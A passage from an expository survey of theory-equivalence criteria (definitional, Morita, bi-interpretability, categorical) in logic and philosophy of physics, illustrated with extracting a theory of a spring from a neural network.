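| Isomorphic | they differ only in the labels of their elements | measure, but not see labels |
| Compositional | each one's functions are combinations of the other's | also feed one measurement into another |
| Computational | the same holds once equality tests and branching are allowed | also check whether two results agree, and act on the answer |
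| Definitional | each one's functions are definable from the other's using "every" and "some" | also search through all the elements |

The numbers fall quickly along this scale. An operation that combines two elements of a three-element set has 19,683 possible tables. Ignoring labels reduces these to 3,330 structures, composition reduces them to 411, and the definitional level leaves at most four.

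Tegmark shows what searching adds by comparing the integers under addition with the same structure when zero is also named. An observer who can only add, compare and branch cannot always produce zero. If the observer is given only the number 1, for example, adding yields only positive numbers, and branching only selects among them. An observer who can search every integer can find zero as the only z for which x + z = x for all x. The two structures are therefore definitionally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

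A name cannot always be recovered in this way. *Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-interpretability Apart* (Chen and Meadows, 2025) compares a theory with no vocabulary, whose axioms imply only that there are infinitely many objects, with the same theory plus one name. The two theories are not definitionally equivalent. Zero behaves differently from every other integer, but any object in a bare infinite set could be swapped with any other, so no formula picks one out.

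Tegmark's other example compares a finite, totally ordered set with a set of the same size whose elements all have names. With three elements, the searching observer can define a as the element that is ≤ everything, c as the element that everything is ≤, and b as the one left over. Conversely, given the names, x ≤ y holds exactly when x = a, y = c or x = y. The two structures are thus definitionally equivalent. A symmetry of a structure is a relabelling of its elements that preserves all its functions and relations, and these two structures have only the trivial symmetry, which leaves every element alone. Structures on a single finite set are definitionally equivalent exactly when their symmetries match, so any two structures of the same size with only the trivial symmetry are equivalent.

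That result shows the risk of applying the criterion to one structure at a time. A network that stores numbers to limited precision has finitely many possible states, and the order of the numbers removes all symmetries. The network would then be definitionally equivalent to every other structure with the same number of states and no symmetries, including many that have nothing to do with springs. The definitions that establish this equivalence may amount to enormous lookup tables.

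Comparing theories is more demanding than comparing single models, because one formula has to work in every model. The definition of ≤ from a, b and c works for three elements, but the theory of order also has models with four elements and models with no first element, such as the integers, so no list of names can define ≤ in all of them. An engineer will therefore learn more by comparing theories that cover many springs, weights and starting positions than by comparing a single network state space with a single physical one.

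Tegmark thinks intelligent observers come close to the computational kind, though with limited powers of measurement and calculation. Definitional observers appear not to exist, since nobody has access to more than a small fraction of what physically exists. A trained network also looks computational, because its layers feed their results into one another and many networks have units that output zero unless their input is positive, which is a simple kind of branching.

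If the engineer measures positions from the ceiling, the spring's rest point is no longer zero, but it can be defined as the only position where a weight released without a push stays still. A network that only applies its rule to the positions it receives might never compute that number. Definitional equivalence would still count the rest point as part of the extracted theory, so a verdict of "same theory" does not mean that the network can compute everything the physicist can.

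Such a definition can also be used in a proof, without a search. Mathematicians can prove that only zero leaves all integers unchanged when added to them, without inspecting every integer. AI systems now prove theorems too, and one that can reason about its own rule could derive the rest point without trying every position. The computational observer is a better comparison for a network that predicts positions than for a system that writes proofs.

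A much more extreme gap between defining and computing arises when two theories can define each other's terms but only one has a computable model. A model is computable if its objects can be numbered so that a program can answer every basic question about them. One example starts with the usual axioms of arithmetic, known as Peano arithmetic, and adds the false axiom that they are inconsistent. The resulting theory is consistent, but a 1959 theorem of Stanley Tennenbaum implies that it has no computable model. Fedor Pakhomov showed that it is nevertheless definitionally equivalent to a theory that has one. Albert Visser and Harvey Friedman also note in *When Bi-interpretability implies Synonymy* (2025) that definitional equivalence does not preserve the property of having a computable model. However, Lutz and Walsh constructed a consistent theory for which no definitionally equivalent theory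 has a computable model.

### Whether a program can decide

For finite structures, a program can decide both compositional and definitional equivalence. Tegmark's procedure for compositional equivalence always stops. It starts with the functions that return one of their inputs, combines them with the functions of one structure until nothing new appears, and checks whether the results include the other structure's functions. It then repeats this in the other direction. On a single set of n elements, with functions of at most d inputs, it considers at most n^(n^d) functions for a given number of inputs. With two inputs, that is 19,683 for three elements and about 4.3 billion for four. Tegmark estimates that classifying every two-input operation on four elements this way would take far more than 100,000 years of processor time. For definitional equivalence, a program can list all the symmetries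 and compare them.

No program can decide definitional equivalence for all first-order theories. A theory is definitionally equivalent to a self-contradictory one only if it is self-contradictory itself, so such a program could determine whether any given theory is self-contradictory. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Chen and Meadows describe the form of the problem more exactly, as finding a pair of translations such that, for each of infinitely many formulas, a suitable proof exists.

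Equivalence is easier to confirm if both theories have finitely many symbols and axioms. Verifying a proposed pair of translations then takes only finitely many proofs, one for each translated axiom and one for the round trip of each symbol. A program that tries every translation and every proof in turn will eventually confirm the equivalence if it holds. If it does not hold, the program may run forever, so a long search that finds no translation does not prove that none exists. Sometimes a separate argument does prove this, as the two weights with the same motion do for mass.

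Some infinite structures are regular enough to have a finite description, which places them between finite structures and arbitrary theories. For example, a short list of forbidden patterns, such as a < b < c < a, helps specify which arrangements of points can occur in the usual order of the rational numbers. In *Decidability of Interpretability*, Feller and Pinsker (2026) study a class of such structures that matters for understanding how hard puzzles like graph colouring are to compute. They first reduce each structure to a simpler core that represents the same puzzle. They then prove that, under some further conditions, a program can decide whether two cores are bi-interpretable. Bi-interpretability is weaker than definitional equivalence because a translation can build an object out of several of the other side's objects, and translating there and back only has to produce an isomorphic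 copy of the original, provided the isomorphism is definable.

When Feller and Pinsker wrote in February 2026, it was still an open problem to decide whether two structures of this kind on the same set can define each other's relations in full first-order logic.

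## Theories that speak of different kinds of object

Mathematicians have axiomatized plane geometry with three different choices of basic objects. David Hilbert's axioms are about points and lines, Alfred Tarski's are about points alone, and Wolfram Schwabhäuser and Lesław Szczerba's are about lines alone. No two of these versions are definitionally equivalent.

In the geometry of points, two different points stand in for the line through them, and a basic relation, collinearity, holds between three points on one line. In the geometry of lines, two crossing lines stand in for the point where they meet, and the basic relation holds between three lines that pass through one point. LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, applies this to Playfair's axiom, which states that if a point is not on a line, some line through the point is parallel to that line. With points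 only, the axiom states that if p, q and r are not collinear, there is another point s such that no point is collinear both with p and s and with q and r. With lines only, it states that if w and z cross at a place not on x, some line through that crossing never meets x.

The geometry of points and the geometry of lines are not definitionally equivalent because they can describe the same plane with different numbers of objects. The smallest plane that satisfies Playfair's axiom has four points and six lines, one for each pair of points, so it has four objects in the first geometry and six in the second. Explicit definitions cannot change the number of objects. Definitional equivalence looks too strict as a criterion, since a geometer can restate any claim about lines as a claim about pairs of points.

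### Defining a new kind of object

Barrett and Halvorson remove the restriction by letting a theory define new sorts. A sort is a kind of object with its own variables, so that "for every point" and "for every line" are different expressions. In a model, each sort has its own non-empty set of objects, and the sets do not overlap. A theory can define a new sort in four ways:

- A product sort has one object for each pair of old objects. A theory with a sort of positions and a sort of velocities can define states of motion like this.
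- A coproduct sort is the disjoint union of two old sorts. It puts all their objects together without merging any. An astronomer with a sort of planets and a sort of moons can define a sort of bodies.
- A subsort contains the old objects that satisfy some formula, such as the planets that have a moon. The theory must already imply that there is at least one.
- A quotient sort counts old objects as one if they stand in a chosen relation. Counting parallel lines as one gives directions. The theory must imply that everything bears the relation to itself, that the relation holds both ways, and that if it holds between x and y and between y and z, it holds between x and z.

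Each definition also introduces functions that link the new sort to the old ones. For a product sort, these are π₁ and π₂, which return the first and second members of a pair, and the definition is

∀x∀y∃!z (π₁(z) = x ∧ π₂(z) = y),

where ∃! means "there is exactly one". For a quotient sort, a function ε takes each old object to its new one. The definition states that ε(x₁) = ε(x₂) exactly when x₁ and x₂ stand in the chosen relation, and that every new object comes from some old one.

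Three of the four methods are enough to build lines out of points. In the smallest plane, the four points form 16 ordered pairs, of which 12 contain two different points. If pairs count as one when all their points are on the same line, each line corresponds to two pairs, one in each order, which gives six lines. The reverse construction starts with 36 ordered pairs of lines and keeps the 24 that cross. Three lines pass through each point, so six of these pairs cross there, and counting those six as one gives four points.

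A Morita extension of a theory is the theory plus explicit definitions of new symbols, which may include new sorts. Two theories are Morita equivalent if each has a finite chain of Morita extensions and the two chains end in logically equivalent theories. A chain of definitional extensions always reduces to a single extension, but a chain of Morita extensions may not, because a new sort must be added before a predicate for it can be defined. The name comes from Kiiti Morita's work on a similar relation between algebraic structures called rings.

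Barrett and Halvorson show that the theorems about definitional extensions carry over with small changes. A Morita extension has no new consequences in the old vocabulary. Each model of the original theory still determines a model of the extension, but only up to isomorphism, since it does not matter which things serve as the pairs. Every sentence of the extension has an equivalent in the old vocabulary, but translating a formula with a free variable of a new sort requires specifying old objects that determine the variable's value. For example, "point p is on line x" has no direct translation into the geometry of points, because that theory has no variables for lines. Given two points a and b that determine x, the formula becomes "p is collinear with a and b".

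### Two predicates or two sorts

Barrett and Halvorson compare their two-kinds theory, which divides everything into things that are P and things that are Q, with a theory that has two sorts, A and B. The two-sorts theory needs no axioms because the logic already requires A and B to be non-empty and separate. The two theories seem to have the same content, but they are not definitionally equivalent because they have different sorts.

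However, they are Morita equivalent. The two-kinds theory can define A as the subsort of things that are P, and B as the subsort of things that are Q. Both definitions are admissible because the axioms imply that something is P and something is Q. The two-sorts theory can first define a general sort of things as the disjoint union of A and B, and then define P as true of the things that come from A and Q as true of those from B.

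All four axioms of the two-kinds theory now follow in the extended two-sorts theory. Something is P and something is Q because A and B are non-empty. Everything is P or Q because every object in the union comes from A or B, and nothing is both because no object in the union comes from both. Conversely, the two-kinds axioms imply that each thing comes from exactly one object of A or exactly one object of B, but not both, which is the definition of the union.

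The same method can match a theory extracted from a network to a human theory with different objects. Suppose the physicist's theory of the spring has a sort of positions and a sort of velocities, while the theory from the engineer's network has only a sort of states and two relations between them, E and F. The physicist can define a state as a pair of a position and a velocity. The engineer can define positions by treating states related by E as the same position, and velocities by treating states related by F as the same velocity. For this to work, the extracted theory must imply that for any states s and t, exactly one state stands in E to s and in F to t. Otherwise some combination of position and velocity might have no state, or more than one.

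### What comes back from a round trip

Logicians had another way to compare theories with different objects. They used interpretations, which are freer than the translations used for definitional equivalence. An interpretation may represent an object of one theory by a list of objects of the other, use only some of the lists, and count different lists as the same object. Freire and Hamkins (2020) give two familiar examples in *Bi-interpretation in Weak Set Theories*. The pair of real numbers (a, b) can represent the complex number a + bi. Pairs of integers can represent fractions, with (1, 2) and (2, 4) counted as one fraction because 1 × 4 = 2 × 2.

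An interpretation of one theory in another is a recipe for building a model of the interpreted theory inside any model of the other. If each theory has an interpretation in the other, a logician can start with a model of either, build a model of the other inside it, and then build a model of the original theory inside that. Three relations between theories differ in how closely this final model must match the starting one.

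| Relation | What the round trip returns |
|---|---|
| Mutual interpretability | some model of the starting theory, possibly very unlike the original |
| Bi-interpretability | a copy of the original model, with an isomorphism that the theory can define |
| Definitional equivalence | the original model itself |

Mutual interpretability is far too loose a criterion of sameness. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of integers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Inside any model of ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, logicians can build one model in which the hypothesis is true and another in which it is false. Set theory with the hypothesis and set theory with its negation are therefore mutually interpretable, although they contradict each other.

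They are not bi-interpretable, because the interpretations lose information. A logician can get a model in which the hypothesis is true by keeping only the "constructible" sets, but no later step can recover the others. Other interpretations would not help, because Ali Enayat proved that two different theories that both include the axioms of ZF are never bi-interpretable. Freire and Hamkins found that this result does not extend to weaker set theories. For instance, every model of ZF is bi-interpretable with a model of Ernst Zermelo's older axioms in which the ZF axiom of replacement is false.

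Some theories are bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent, such as the theory of infinitely many objects and the same theory with a name for one object. Chen and Meadows use triples of objects to build a model with a name from a model without one. A triple (x, y, z) stands for x if y = z, and the triples in which y and z differ all stand for one extra object, which gets the name. Discarding the named object then gives a copy of the original model, in which (x, x, x) stands for x.

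Chen and Meadows also discuss two theories that logicians actually use. One is second-order arithmetic, which is about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The other is a set theory in which every set is countable, meaning that all its members can be put in a list indexed by the natural numbers. A relation between numbers can encode such a set, along with its members, their members and so on. Many relations encode the same set, so the interpretation has to treat those relations as one object. The two theories are bi-interpretable, but in 2024 Enayat and Mateusz Łełyk proved that they are not definitionally equivalent, assuming that a very large kind of infinite set exists. Chen and Meadows prove this assuming only that one of the two theories is consistent.

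Friedman and Visser found conditions under which the two criteria agree. When two bi-interpretable theories can both encode finite lists of their own objects, as ordinary arithmetic and set theory can, they are definitionally equivalent if both interpretations represent each object by a single object and never count different objects as one. The proof in *When Bi-interpretability implies Synonymy* adapts the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, which states that if each of two collections can be paired one to one with part of the other, the whole collections can be too. Both interpretations must keep different objects distinct, because Friedman and Visser also give two theories that are not definitionally equivalent even though they meet every other condition and only one of the interpretations counts different objects as the same.

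Morita equivalence and bi-interpretability both allow pairs, subcollections and equivalence classes, and differ only in that Morita equivalence always allows disjoint unions. If a theory has at least two objects, an interpretation can imitate a disjoint union with triples (x, y, z), using "y = z" and "y ≠ z" as labels for the two parts. If it has only one object, every list just repeats that object, so no interpretation of this kind can produce two. A Morita extension can, by forming the union of the sort with a copy of itself. So the theory "there is exactly one thing" is Morita equivalent to the theory "there are exactly two things, named a and b".

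A natural amendment makes Morita equivalence a special case of bi-interpretability. The amendment excludes this example if interpretations can build objects only from lists. In *Beyond Linguistic Interpretation in Theory Comparison*, Meadows (2023) places Morita equivalence in a single framework with many other relations between theories and answers questions that Barrett and Halvorson had left open. LeBrun considers Morita equivalence and bi-interpretability about equally strict and leaves open whether they ever give different results for physical theories.

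### Three objects or seven

A criterion that treats a theory with one object as equivalent to a theory with two will seem too loose to anyone who thinks a theory's content includes what exists. Hilary Putnam's best-known example raises the same worry. In it, two people count the objects in a world that has three basic objects. One counts three. The other, who holds that any two or more objects make up a further object, their sum, counts seven: the three basic objects, the three sums of two, and the sum of all three. Putnam held that neither count is right until someone chooses how to use the word "object", a view he called conceptual relativity.

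The two ways of counting are Morita equivalent. Three objects form 27 ordered triples. Counting triples with the same members as one leaves seven, of which three have a single member, three have two and one has all three. In the other direction, the basic objects are the subsort of objects with no smaller parts.

This equivalence holds only when the number of basic objects is fixed. If there are n basic objects, including their sums gives 2ⁿ − 1 objects in total. A fixed series of pairings and unions can build a number of objects that grows only as a power of n, which is too few when n is large. A theory that allows any number of basic objects is therefore not Morita equivalent to a theory of those objects and all their sums. Because Putnam's example uses a single small world, it makes the two ways of talking look more alike than they are in general.

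Putnam and Nelson Goodman also used the geometries of points and lines to argue for conceptual relativity. Barrett and Halvorson (2016), in *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity*, prove that the two geometries are equally correct in an exact sense, but argue that this does not undermine metaphysical realism, the view that the world is a certain way whatever concepts people use. A realist can accept both geometries as true descriptions of one plane, just as the Latin and English versions of the *Principia* can both be true.

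This still leaves the question of what a realist should believe exists. LeBrun treats the two geometries as theories of spacetime and shows that three plausible claims about them are inconsistent:

1. Equivalent theories are committed to the same kinds of object.
2. A theory is committed to exactly the kinds of object that it quantifies over, that is, those covered by its "there is".
3. The geometries of points and lines are equivalent but quantify over different kinds of object.

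By the second claim, only the geometry of points is committed to points. By the other two, both geometries must have the same commitments.

LeBrun rejects the second claim, which comes from Quine and is standard among metaphysicians. This creates a difficulty, because metaphysicians often use the claim to avoid unwanted objects. For example, someone who does not believe in holes may replace "there is a hole in the cheese" with "the cheese is perforated". If the two theories are equivalent, the replacement does not change what the speaker is committed to.

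Others may reject the third claim and conclude that Morita equivalence is too loose. They could hold that points are fundamental and lines are not, so the two geometries differ on what the world is made of. LeBrun's argument does not apply to this view, because it is about theories of commitment that do not distinguish fundamental objects from others. The objection seems weak for lines, which add nothing to what a geometer can state with points and collinearity. It is stronger for the theories of one thing and two things, because those theories are only about how many things there are.

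Morita equivalence may be enough for an engineer who wants to know whether the network's theory supports the same claims as the physicist's. But it does not show which objects are basic in the network's theory, so an engineer who wants to know the network's ontology also has to compare the sorts.

### How far apart two theories are

Two theories that fail all these tests may still differ very little. In *Distances Between Formal Theories*, Friend, Khaled and colleagues (2018) propose to measure the difference. They first consider counting the axioms one would have to add or remove to turn one theory into the other. But "and" can join any finite number of axioms into one, so two theories with the same vocabulary and finitely many axioms are never more than two such changes apart.

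They prefer to count concepts. Each step either adds one predicate or relation, along with any axioms about it that have no new consequences in the old vocabulary, or removes one that meets the same condition. Replacing a theory with a definitionally equivalent one adds nothing to the count. The conceptual distance between two theories is the smallest number of steps from one to the other, and it is zero exactly when the theories are definitionally equivalent.

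Friend and colleagues prove that the conceptual distance between classical and relativistic kinematics, which describe motion without reference to forces, is one. The concept that separates them is a class of observers at absolute rest, which Lorentz kept and Einstein gave up. With this concept, a relativistic theory can define two events as absolutely simultaneous if they are simultaneous for the observers at rest.

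The number is less informative than it looks, because one relation can encode several. Let R(x, y, z) hold if y = z and x is red, or if y ≠ z and x is heavy. In any world with at least two objects, we can define "red" and "heavy" from R, and R from them. The same method lets us add the whole vocabulary of a second theory to a first in one step, then remove the first theory's vocabulary in another. Any two consistent theories with finite vocabularies and only infinite models are therefore at most two concepts apart, even if one is about planets and the other about prices.

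The kinematics result is interesting mainly because it identifies the missing concept, a simple property of observers. The same is true of the spring. If the theory extracted from the network has only the ratio k/m, it is one concept away from a theory with separate masses and stiffnesses, because once mass is added, stiffness can be defined as the ratio times the mass. Knowing that the missing concept is mass helps the engineer more than knowing that the distance is one.

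## Theories with matching collections of models

Morita equivalence is hard to apply in physics because physicists seldom write their theories in first-order logic. They do have collections of models, such as all the spacetimes that general relativity allows. Pairing these models one to one is too loose a criterion, so Halvorson suggested also comparing the relationships among the models, according to Weatherall. Category theory, which Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane began in the 1940s, provides an exact way to do this.

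### Objects, arrows and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows. Each arrow runs from one object to another or from an object to itself. If f runs from A to B and g from B to C, they must have a composite arrow g∘f from A to C. Composition must be associative, so that h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f. Every object also needs an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. In the category of sets, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions between them. In a theory's category of models, the objects are the models and the arrows are maps that preserve their structure. Two objects are isomorphic if arrows run between them in both directions and each undoes the other.

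A functor is a map from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves identity arrows and composition. A functor F from C to D is an equivalence of categories if it is:

- full, meaning that every arrow in D from F(A) to F(B) comes from some arrow in C from A to B;
- faithful, meaning that different arrows from A to B go to different arrows in D;
- essentially surjective, meaning that every object of D is isomorphic to F(A) for some A in C.

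When F is an equivalence, there is also a functor from D to C, and applying one functor and then the other takes each object to an isomorphic one. Two categories can therefore be equivalent even if one has many isomorphic copies of an object and the other has only one.

The spring's one Newtonian model corresponds to a Lagrangian L + C for every number C. Suppose the Newtonian category contains only that model and its identity arrow, and a functor F sends every L + C to that model. If the Lagrangian category has only identity arrows, F is not full, because the Newtonian identity arrow runs from F(L) to F(L + 5), which are the same object, but no arrow runs from L to L + 5. We can treat C as physically meaningless by adding exactly one arrow from each Lagrangian to each of the others, which makes F an equivalence.

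Weatherall (2018), in *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?*, states the criterion for physical theories in two parts. Two theories are categorically equivalent if:

1. their categories of models are equivalent, and
2. the functors that make them equivalent preserve empirical content.

Weatherall and Meskhidze (2024), in *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?*, put the second part in symbols. Let W be a category of observable states of the world, described in terms neutral between the theories. Let E₁ and E₂ be functors that assign observable consequences to the models of each theory. If F maps models of theory 1 to models of theory 2, and G maps models of theory 2 to models of theory 1, then E₂∘F = E₁ and E₁∘G = E₂ must hold, which means that each model is mapped to one with the same observable consequences. There is no general method for specifying W, so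 philosophers have to do it case by case.

### Potentials, fields and surplus structure

Physicists can state the classical theory of electricity and magnetism using either fields or potentials. The fields determine the forces on charged particles. The potentials are quantities whose rates of change give the fields. Take a magnetic field at right angles to a flat sheet. Its strength B comes from a potential with two components, a₁ in the x direction and a₂ in the y direction:

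B = ∂a₂/∂x − ∂a₁/∂y

The potentials (0, bx) and (−by, 0) both give a uniform field of strength b. More generally, for any smooth function χ, adding (∂χ/∂x, ∂χ/∂y) to a potential leaves B unchanged, because the two new terms cancel. Physicists call this a gauge transformation. Choosing χ = −bxy turns (0, bx) into (−by, 0).

Many potentials give the same field, so the potential and field versions of a theory fail Glymour's test of a unique match between models. Physicists still use the two versions interchangeably. Weatherall explains that they regard potentials that differ by a gauge transformation as descriptions of the same situation. The category of potentials is equivalent to the category of fields if and only if it includes gauge transformations as arrows.

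The functor from potentials to fields then fails to be full, as it did for the spring. Philosophers who use this method treat such a failure as the mark of surplus structure, meaning features of a formalism that differ where we take the world to be the same. The idea comes from a classification by John Baez and his colleagues. If a functor from one theory to another preserves empirical content, the first theory has more structure when the functor is not full, more "stuff" when it is not faithful, and more properties when it is not essentially surjective. Some philosophers dispute that this is the right notion of surplus structure. Weatherall regards the result for potentials as a check on the method, since potentials were already thought to contain something extra.

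The equivalence also depends on what counts as an observation. Classical charged particles respond only to the fields, but this is not true of quantum particles. In the Aharonov–Bohm effect, electrons pass on either side of a long thin coil, and switching on the current changes where they land, although the magnetic field outside the coil stays zero. The potential outside the coil does change, and no gauge transformation there can undo the change. Weatherall concludes that any verdict of equivalence is provisional, because later physics may provide a measurement that distinguishes the theories.

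Networks can also have surplus structure. A network could store the sum and difference of the weight's last two positions, or any other two independent mixtures of them, and make the same predictions as one that stores the positions themselves. If the engineer counts each pair of mixtures as a different theory, there are infinitely many theories of one spring, but adding an arrow for each change of mixtures makes them versions of one theory. The engineer cannot decide which approach is right by examining the activations, because the question is what the activations represent.

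### Gravity as a force or as curvature

In the usual version of Newton's theory of gravitation, mass produces a gravitational field that makes bodies accelerate. The geometrized version, also known as Newton–Cartan theory, has no gravitational field. Instead, mass density determines the curvature of spacetime, and bodies in free fall follow the straightest possible paths through it.

Andrzej Trautman proved in 1965 that each model of the usual version determines a unique geometrized model with the same distribution of mass and the same trajectories. Under certain conditions one can also convert a geometrized model into a model of the usual version, but the result is not unique. This is because the usual version divides a falling body's motion into the motion it would have without gravity and the acceleration that gravity adds, and the division can be made in more than one way. For example,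 the usual version has more than one model of a cluster of stars alone in space. In one, the cluster as a whole moves at constant velocity and the only gravity is the stars' pull on one another. In another, a uniform gravitational field also fills space, and the whole cluster falls through it. The stars' motions relative to one another are the same in both. The geometrized version makes no such division, so it has a single model for the two cases.

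Glymour concluded that the two versions are not equivalent, since a geometrized model does not correspond to a unique model of the usual version. Weatherall replies that the same reasoning would make potentials and fields inequivalent. On his account, equivalence depends on whether the two models of the star cluster represent the same situation. If they do, the category of the usual version should include arrows between them, and the two versions are equivalent. If a uniform acceleration of everything is a real physical difference, the versions are not equivalent. Category theory does not settle this, but it narrows a disagreement about two theories to a question about one kind of motion.

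### Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics

Hamiltonian mechanics uses momentum where Lagrangian mechanics uses velocity. For the spring, the momentum is p = ∂L/∂v = mv, and the Hamiltonian is the total energy written as a function of position and momentum:

H = pv − L = p²/2m + ½kx²

Two equations give the motion. The rate of change of x is ∂H/∂p, which is p/m, and the rate of change of p is −∂H/∂x, which is −kx. Together they again give ma = −kx. The step from L to H is called the Legendre transformation.

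Philosophers have disagreed about whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are equivalent and which has less structure. Jill North argued in 2009 that they are inequivalent and that Hamiltonian mechanics has less structure. Erik Curiel argued in 2013 that they are inequivalent because Lagrangian mechanics has less. Thomas Barrett replied in 2014 that neither of the structures North and Curiel had in mind contains the other. In later work, which Weatherall thinks substantially clarified the dispute, Barrett used categories to show that whether the theories are equivalent depends on what one means by them. They are categorically equivalent if a Lagrangian model is a function on positions and velocities and a Hamiltonian model is a function on positions and momenta. They are inequivalent on two other interpretations, one of which Barrett associated with North and the other with Curiel.

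The spring shows that the choice of arrows can make this difference. In units where m and k are both 1, H = ½p² + ½x². Replacing x with p and p with −x leaves H and both equations of motion unchanged. If every arrow in both categories must come from a relabelling of positions, this swap is not an arrow. If the Hamiltonian category includes the swap while the Lagrangian category still allows only relabellings of positions, the Legendre transformation no longer gives a full functor. So an engineer asking whether a network's theory of the spring is Lagrangian or Hamiltonian must first decide whether position has a special status that momentum lacks.

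### What the arrows leave out

An equivalence of categories preserves only the pattern of arrows between objects. A category whose objects are giraffes could be equivalent to the category of groups, given a suitable choice of arrows. Weatherall points out that this is not always a problem, because the arrows may encode what is inside the objects. In the category of sets, for example, a one-element set is one that receives exactly one arrow from every set. The arrows from it to another set correspond to that set's elements, so the arrows alone determine how many elements each set has.

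In other categories, the arrows give almost no information. Barrett and Halvorson describe two theories, each with an infinite list of predicates and an axiom that exactly one thing exists. The free theory has no other axioms. The linked theory adds axioms that if the predicate q₀ is true of that thing, so are all the others. A model of either theory is in effect an infinite list of yes-or-no answers about one object, and each theory has as many non-isomorphic models as there are real numbers. No arrows connect models with different answers, so any one-to-one pairing of the models gives an equivalence of categories. But the theories are not Morita equivalent, because the free theory has no counterpart to q₀. Halvorson's similar pair has no translation for the same reason.

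Barrett and Halvorson hope that categorical equivalence is almost as strict as Morita equivalence under some extra condition, such as a finite vocabulary. Hudetz (2018), in *Definable Categorical Equivalence*, gives counterexamples closer to science, though not in first-order logic. Two theories are categorically equivalent, whatever they are about, if each has only one model up to isomorphism and that model has no symmetries. One could describe a small social network and the other an entire irregular universe. The category of finite-dimensional vector spaces is also equivalent to a category whose objects are the natural numbers and whose arrows are matrices. In this equivalence, the number 3 corresponds to three-dimensional space, but it contains no vectors, so a physicist can't use it to represent forces and add them up as they can with the space.

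Weatherall tries to make the problem precise using a condition that the physicist Robert Geroch suggested in 2013. A category has the "G" property if every equivalence of the category with itself is naturally isomorphic to the identity functor. Every such equivalence then sends each object to an isomorphic one, so an object's place in the network of arrows identifies it up to isomorphism. The category of sets has the property. The category of general relativity does not, if its objects are spacetimes and its arrows are isometries, the one-to-one maps that preserve the spacetime metric. Many spacetimes have no symmetries, so the only arrow from such a spacetime to itself is the identity. Swapping two of these that are not isometric to each other, along with their isometric copies, leaves the pattern of arrows unchanged. The arrows alone therefore don't determine whether a universe without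 symmetries has one galaxy or billions.

Weatherall does not think the "G" property is the right test, however. He compares a theory of directions, whose models are planes with north and east marked, with a theory of two baubles, one red and one blue. Their categories of models both have the property and are equivalent, although a plane contains infinitely many vectors and a model of the bauble theory contains only two objects. A category can also lack the property for a harmless reason. Rings are systems with addition and multiplication in which the order of multiplication may matter. The category of rings lacks the property because reversing that order everywhere can turn a ring into one that is not isomorphic to it, but the reversal looks like a change of convention, like reading from right to left.

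Theories extracted from networks are likely to have the same problem, because lists of activations recorded to many decimal places seldom have exact symmetries. If the engineer allows only exact isomorphisms as arrows, checking for an equivalence of categories may amount to counting models.

### The record on real theories

Despite these examples, Weatherall believes that categorical equivalence has correctly classified every pair of physical theories to which philosophers have applied it, and has sometimes led to new insight. One such pair is general relativity and the theory of Einstein algebras. General relativity is usually written in terms of fields on a collection of spacetime points, and some philosophers have inferred that it treats spacetime as a thing in its own right. An Einstein algebra starts from the possible configurations of fields, without assuming any points. In 2015 Sarita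 Rosenstock, Barrett and Weatherall proved that the two theories are categorically equivalent, with the arrows between models reversed. Weatherall takes this to show that a relativistic spacetime can be understood as a way of encoding how matter may be arranged.

He attributes the criterion's good record to how philosophers have used it, a practice he calls Rosenstock's heuristic. They started with a relation that physicists already cared about and that preserved predictions, such as the Legendre transformation, and then checked whether it was full, faithful and essentially surjective. They did not search all possible functors for an equivalence. The swap of two irregular spacetimes would never come up this way, because it changes what observers in them would see.

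This explains the past verdicts well, but it relies mostly on empirical equivalence, which Weatherall admits is murky. It also rules out only mismatches that someone could observe. Two theories could be categorically equivalent and assign the same observations to their models, even if the unobservable parts of those models differed as much as a plane differs from a pair of baubles. Glymour wanted a criterion for those unobservable parts. The evidence is also narrow, since almost all the cases when Weatherall wrote came from classical field theory. Nobody had applied the method to Schrödinger's and Heisenberg's versions of quantum mechanics, arguably because it was unclear what their models should be.

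### Putting definitions back

Hudetz keeps the functors but requires them to be definable, which means that each must follow a reconstruction manual. The manual assigns each symbol of one theory a formula in the vocabulary of the other. The functor must send each model to the structure obtained by applying the manual to it, or to a copy of that structure, and the same manual must work for every model. The formulas may refer to sets of objects, sets of those sets and so on, as scientists' constructions often do. Two theories are definably categorically equivalent if functors of this kind make their categories equivalent.

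This excludes Barrett and Halvorson's pair. Up to isomorphism, the linked theory has only one model in which q₀ is true, so the manual's formula for q₀ would have to be true in only one model of the free theory. But the formula mentions only finitely many predicates, so if it is true in one model, it is also true in many others that differ only in the remaining predicates.

The criterion is sometimes stricter than Morita equivalence as well. In two dimensions, Euclidean geometry and the Minkowski geometry of special relativity assign different products to a pair of vectors with coordinates (t, x) and (t′, x′):

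- Euclidean: tt′ + xx′
- Minkowski: tt′ − xx′

The two geometries are not Morita equivalent, but they become so if every model comes with a coordinate system, because each theory can then define the other's product by changing a sign. Hudetz considers this result pathological because a choice of coordinates has no physical meaning. His criterion avoids it by letting arrows between models change the coordinates. The models of the two theories then have different symmetries, so their categories are not equivalent.

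Weatherall thinks the proposal is worth pursuing but incomplete. A definition has to be stated in a language, but a category does not come with one, and a physical theory may have no single natural language. Choosing the language could turn out to be the main task, with category theory adding little. Hudetz expects many known equivalences to meet his condition already, because people usually prove that a functor exists by defining it.

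Eleanor March has proposed a criterion that also compares kinematic possibilities, the histories that a theory can describe whether or not they obey its laws. For the spring, these include a weight that moves away at constant speed forever, which would violate Newton's second law. Weatherall and Meskhidze call this approach promising.

In *Found in Translation*, Meadows (2025) replaces the missing language with set theory, which he takes to be the language in which mathematicians describe all their structures. Equivalence must require more than a pair of functions, definable in set theory, that go between the two theories' models and undo each other. That condition alone would make the theory of one-element sets equivalent to the theory of two-element sets. One can turn {a} into {a, {a}}, and {b, c} into {{b, c}}. Neither rule sends two different sets to the same result, so a standard theorem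 combines them into a perfect matching. This matching depends on how the sets are built, which should have no bearing on structures that merely contain one or two things.

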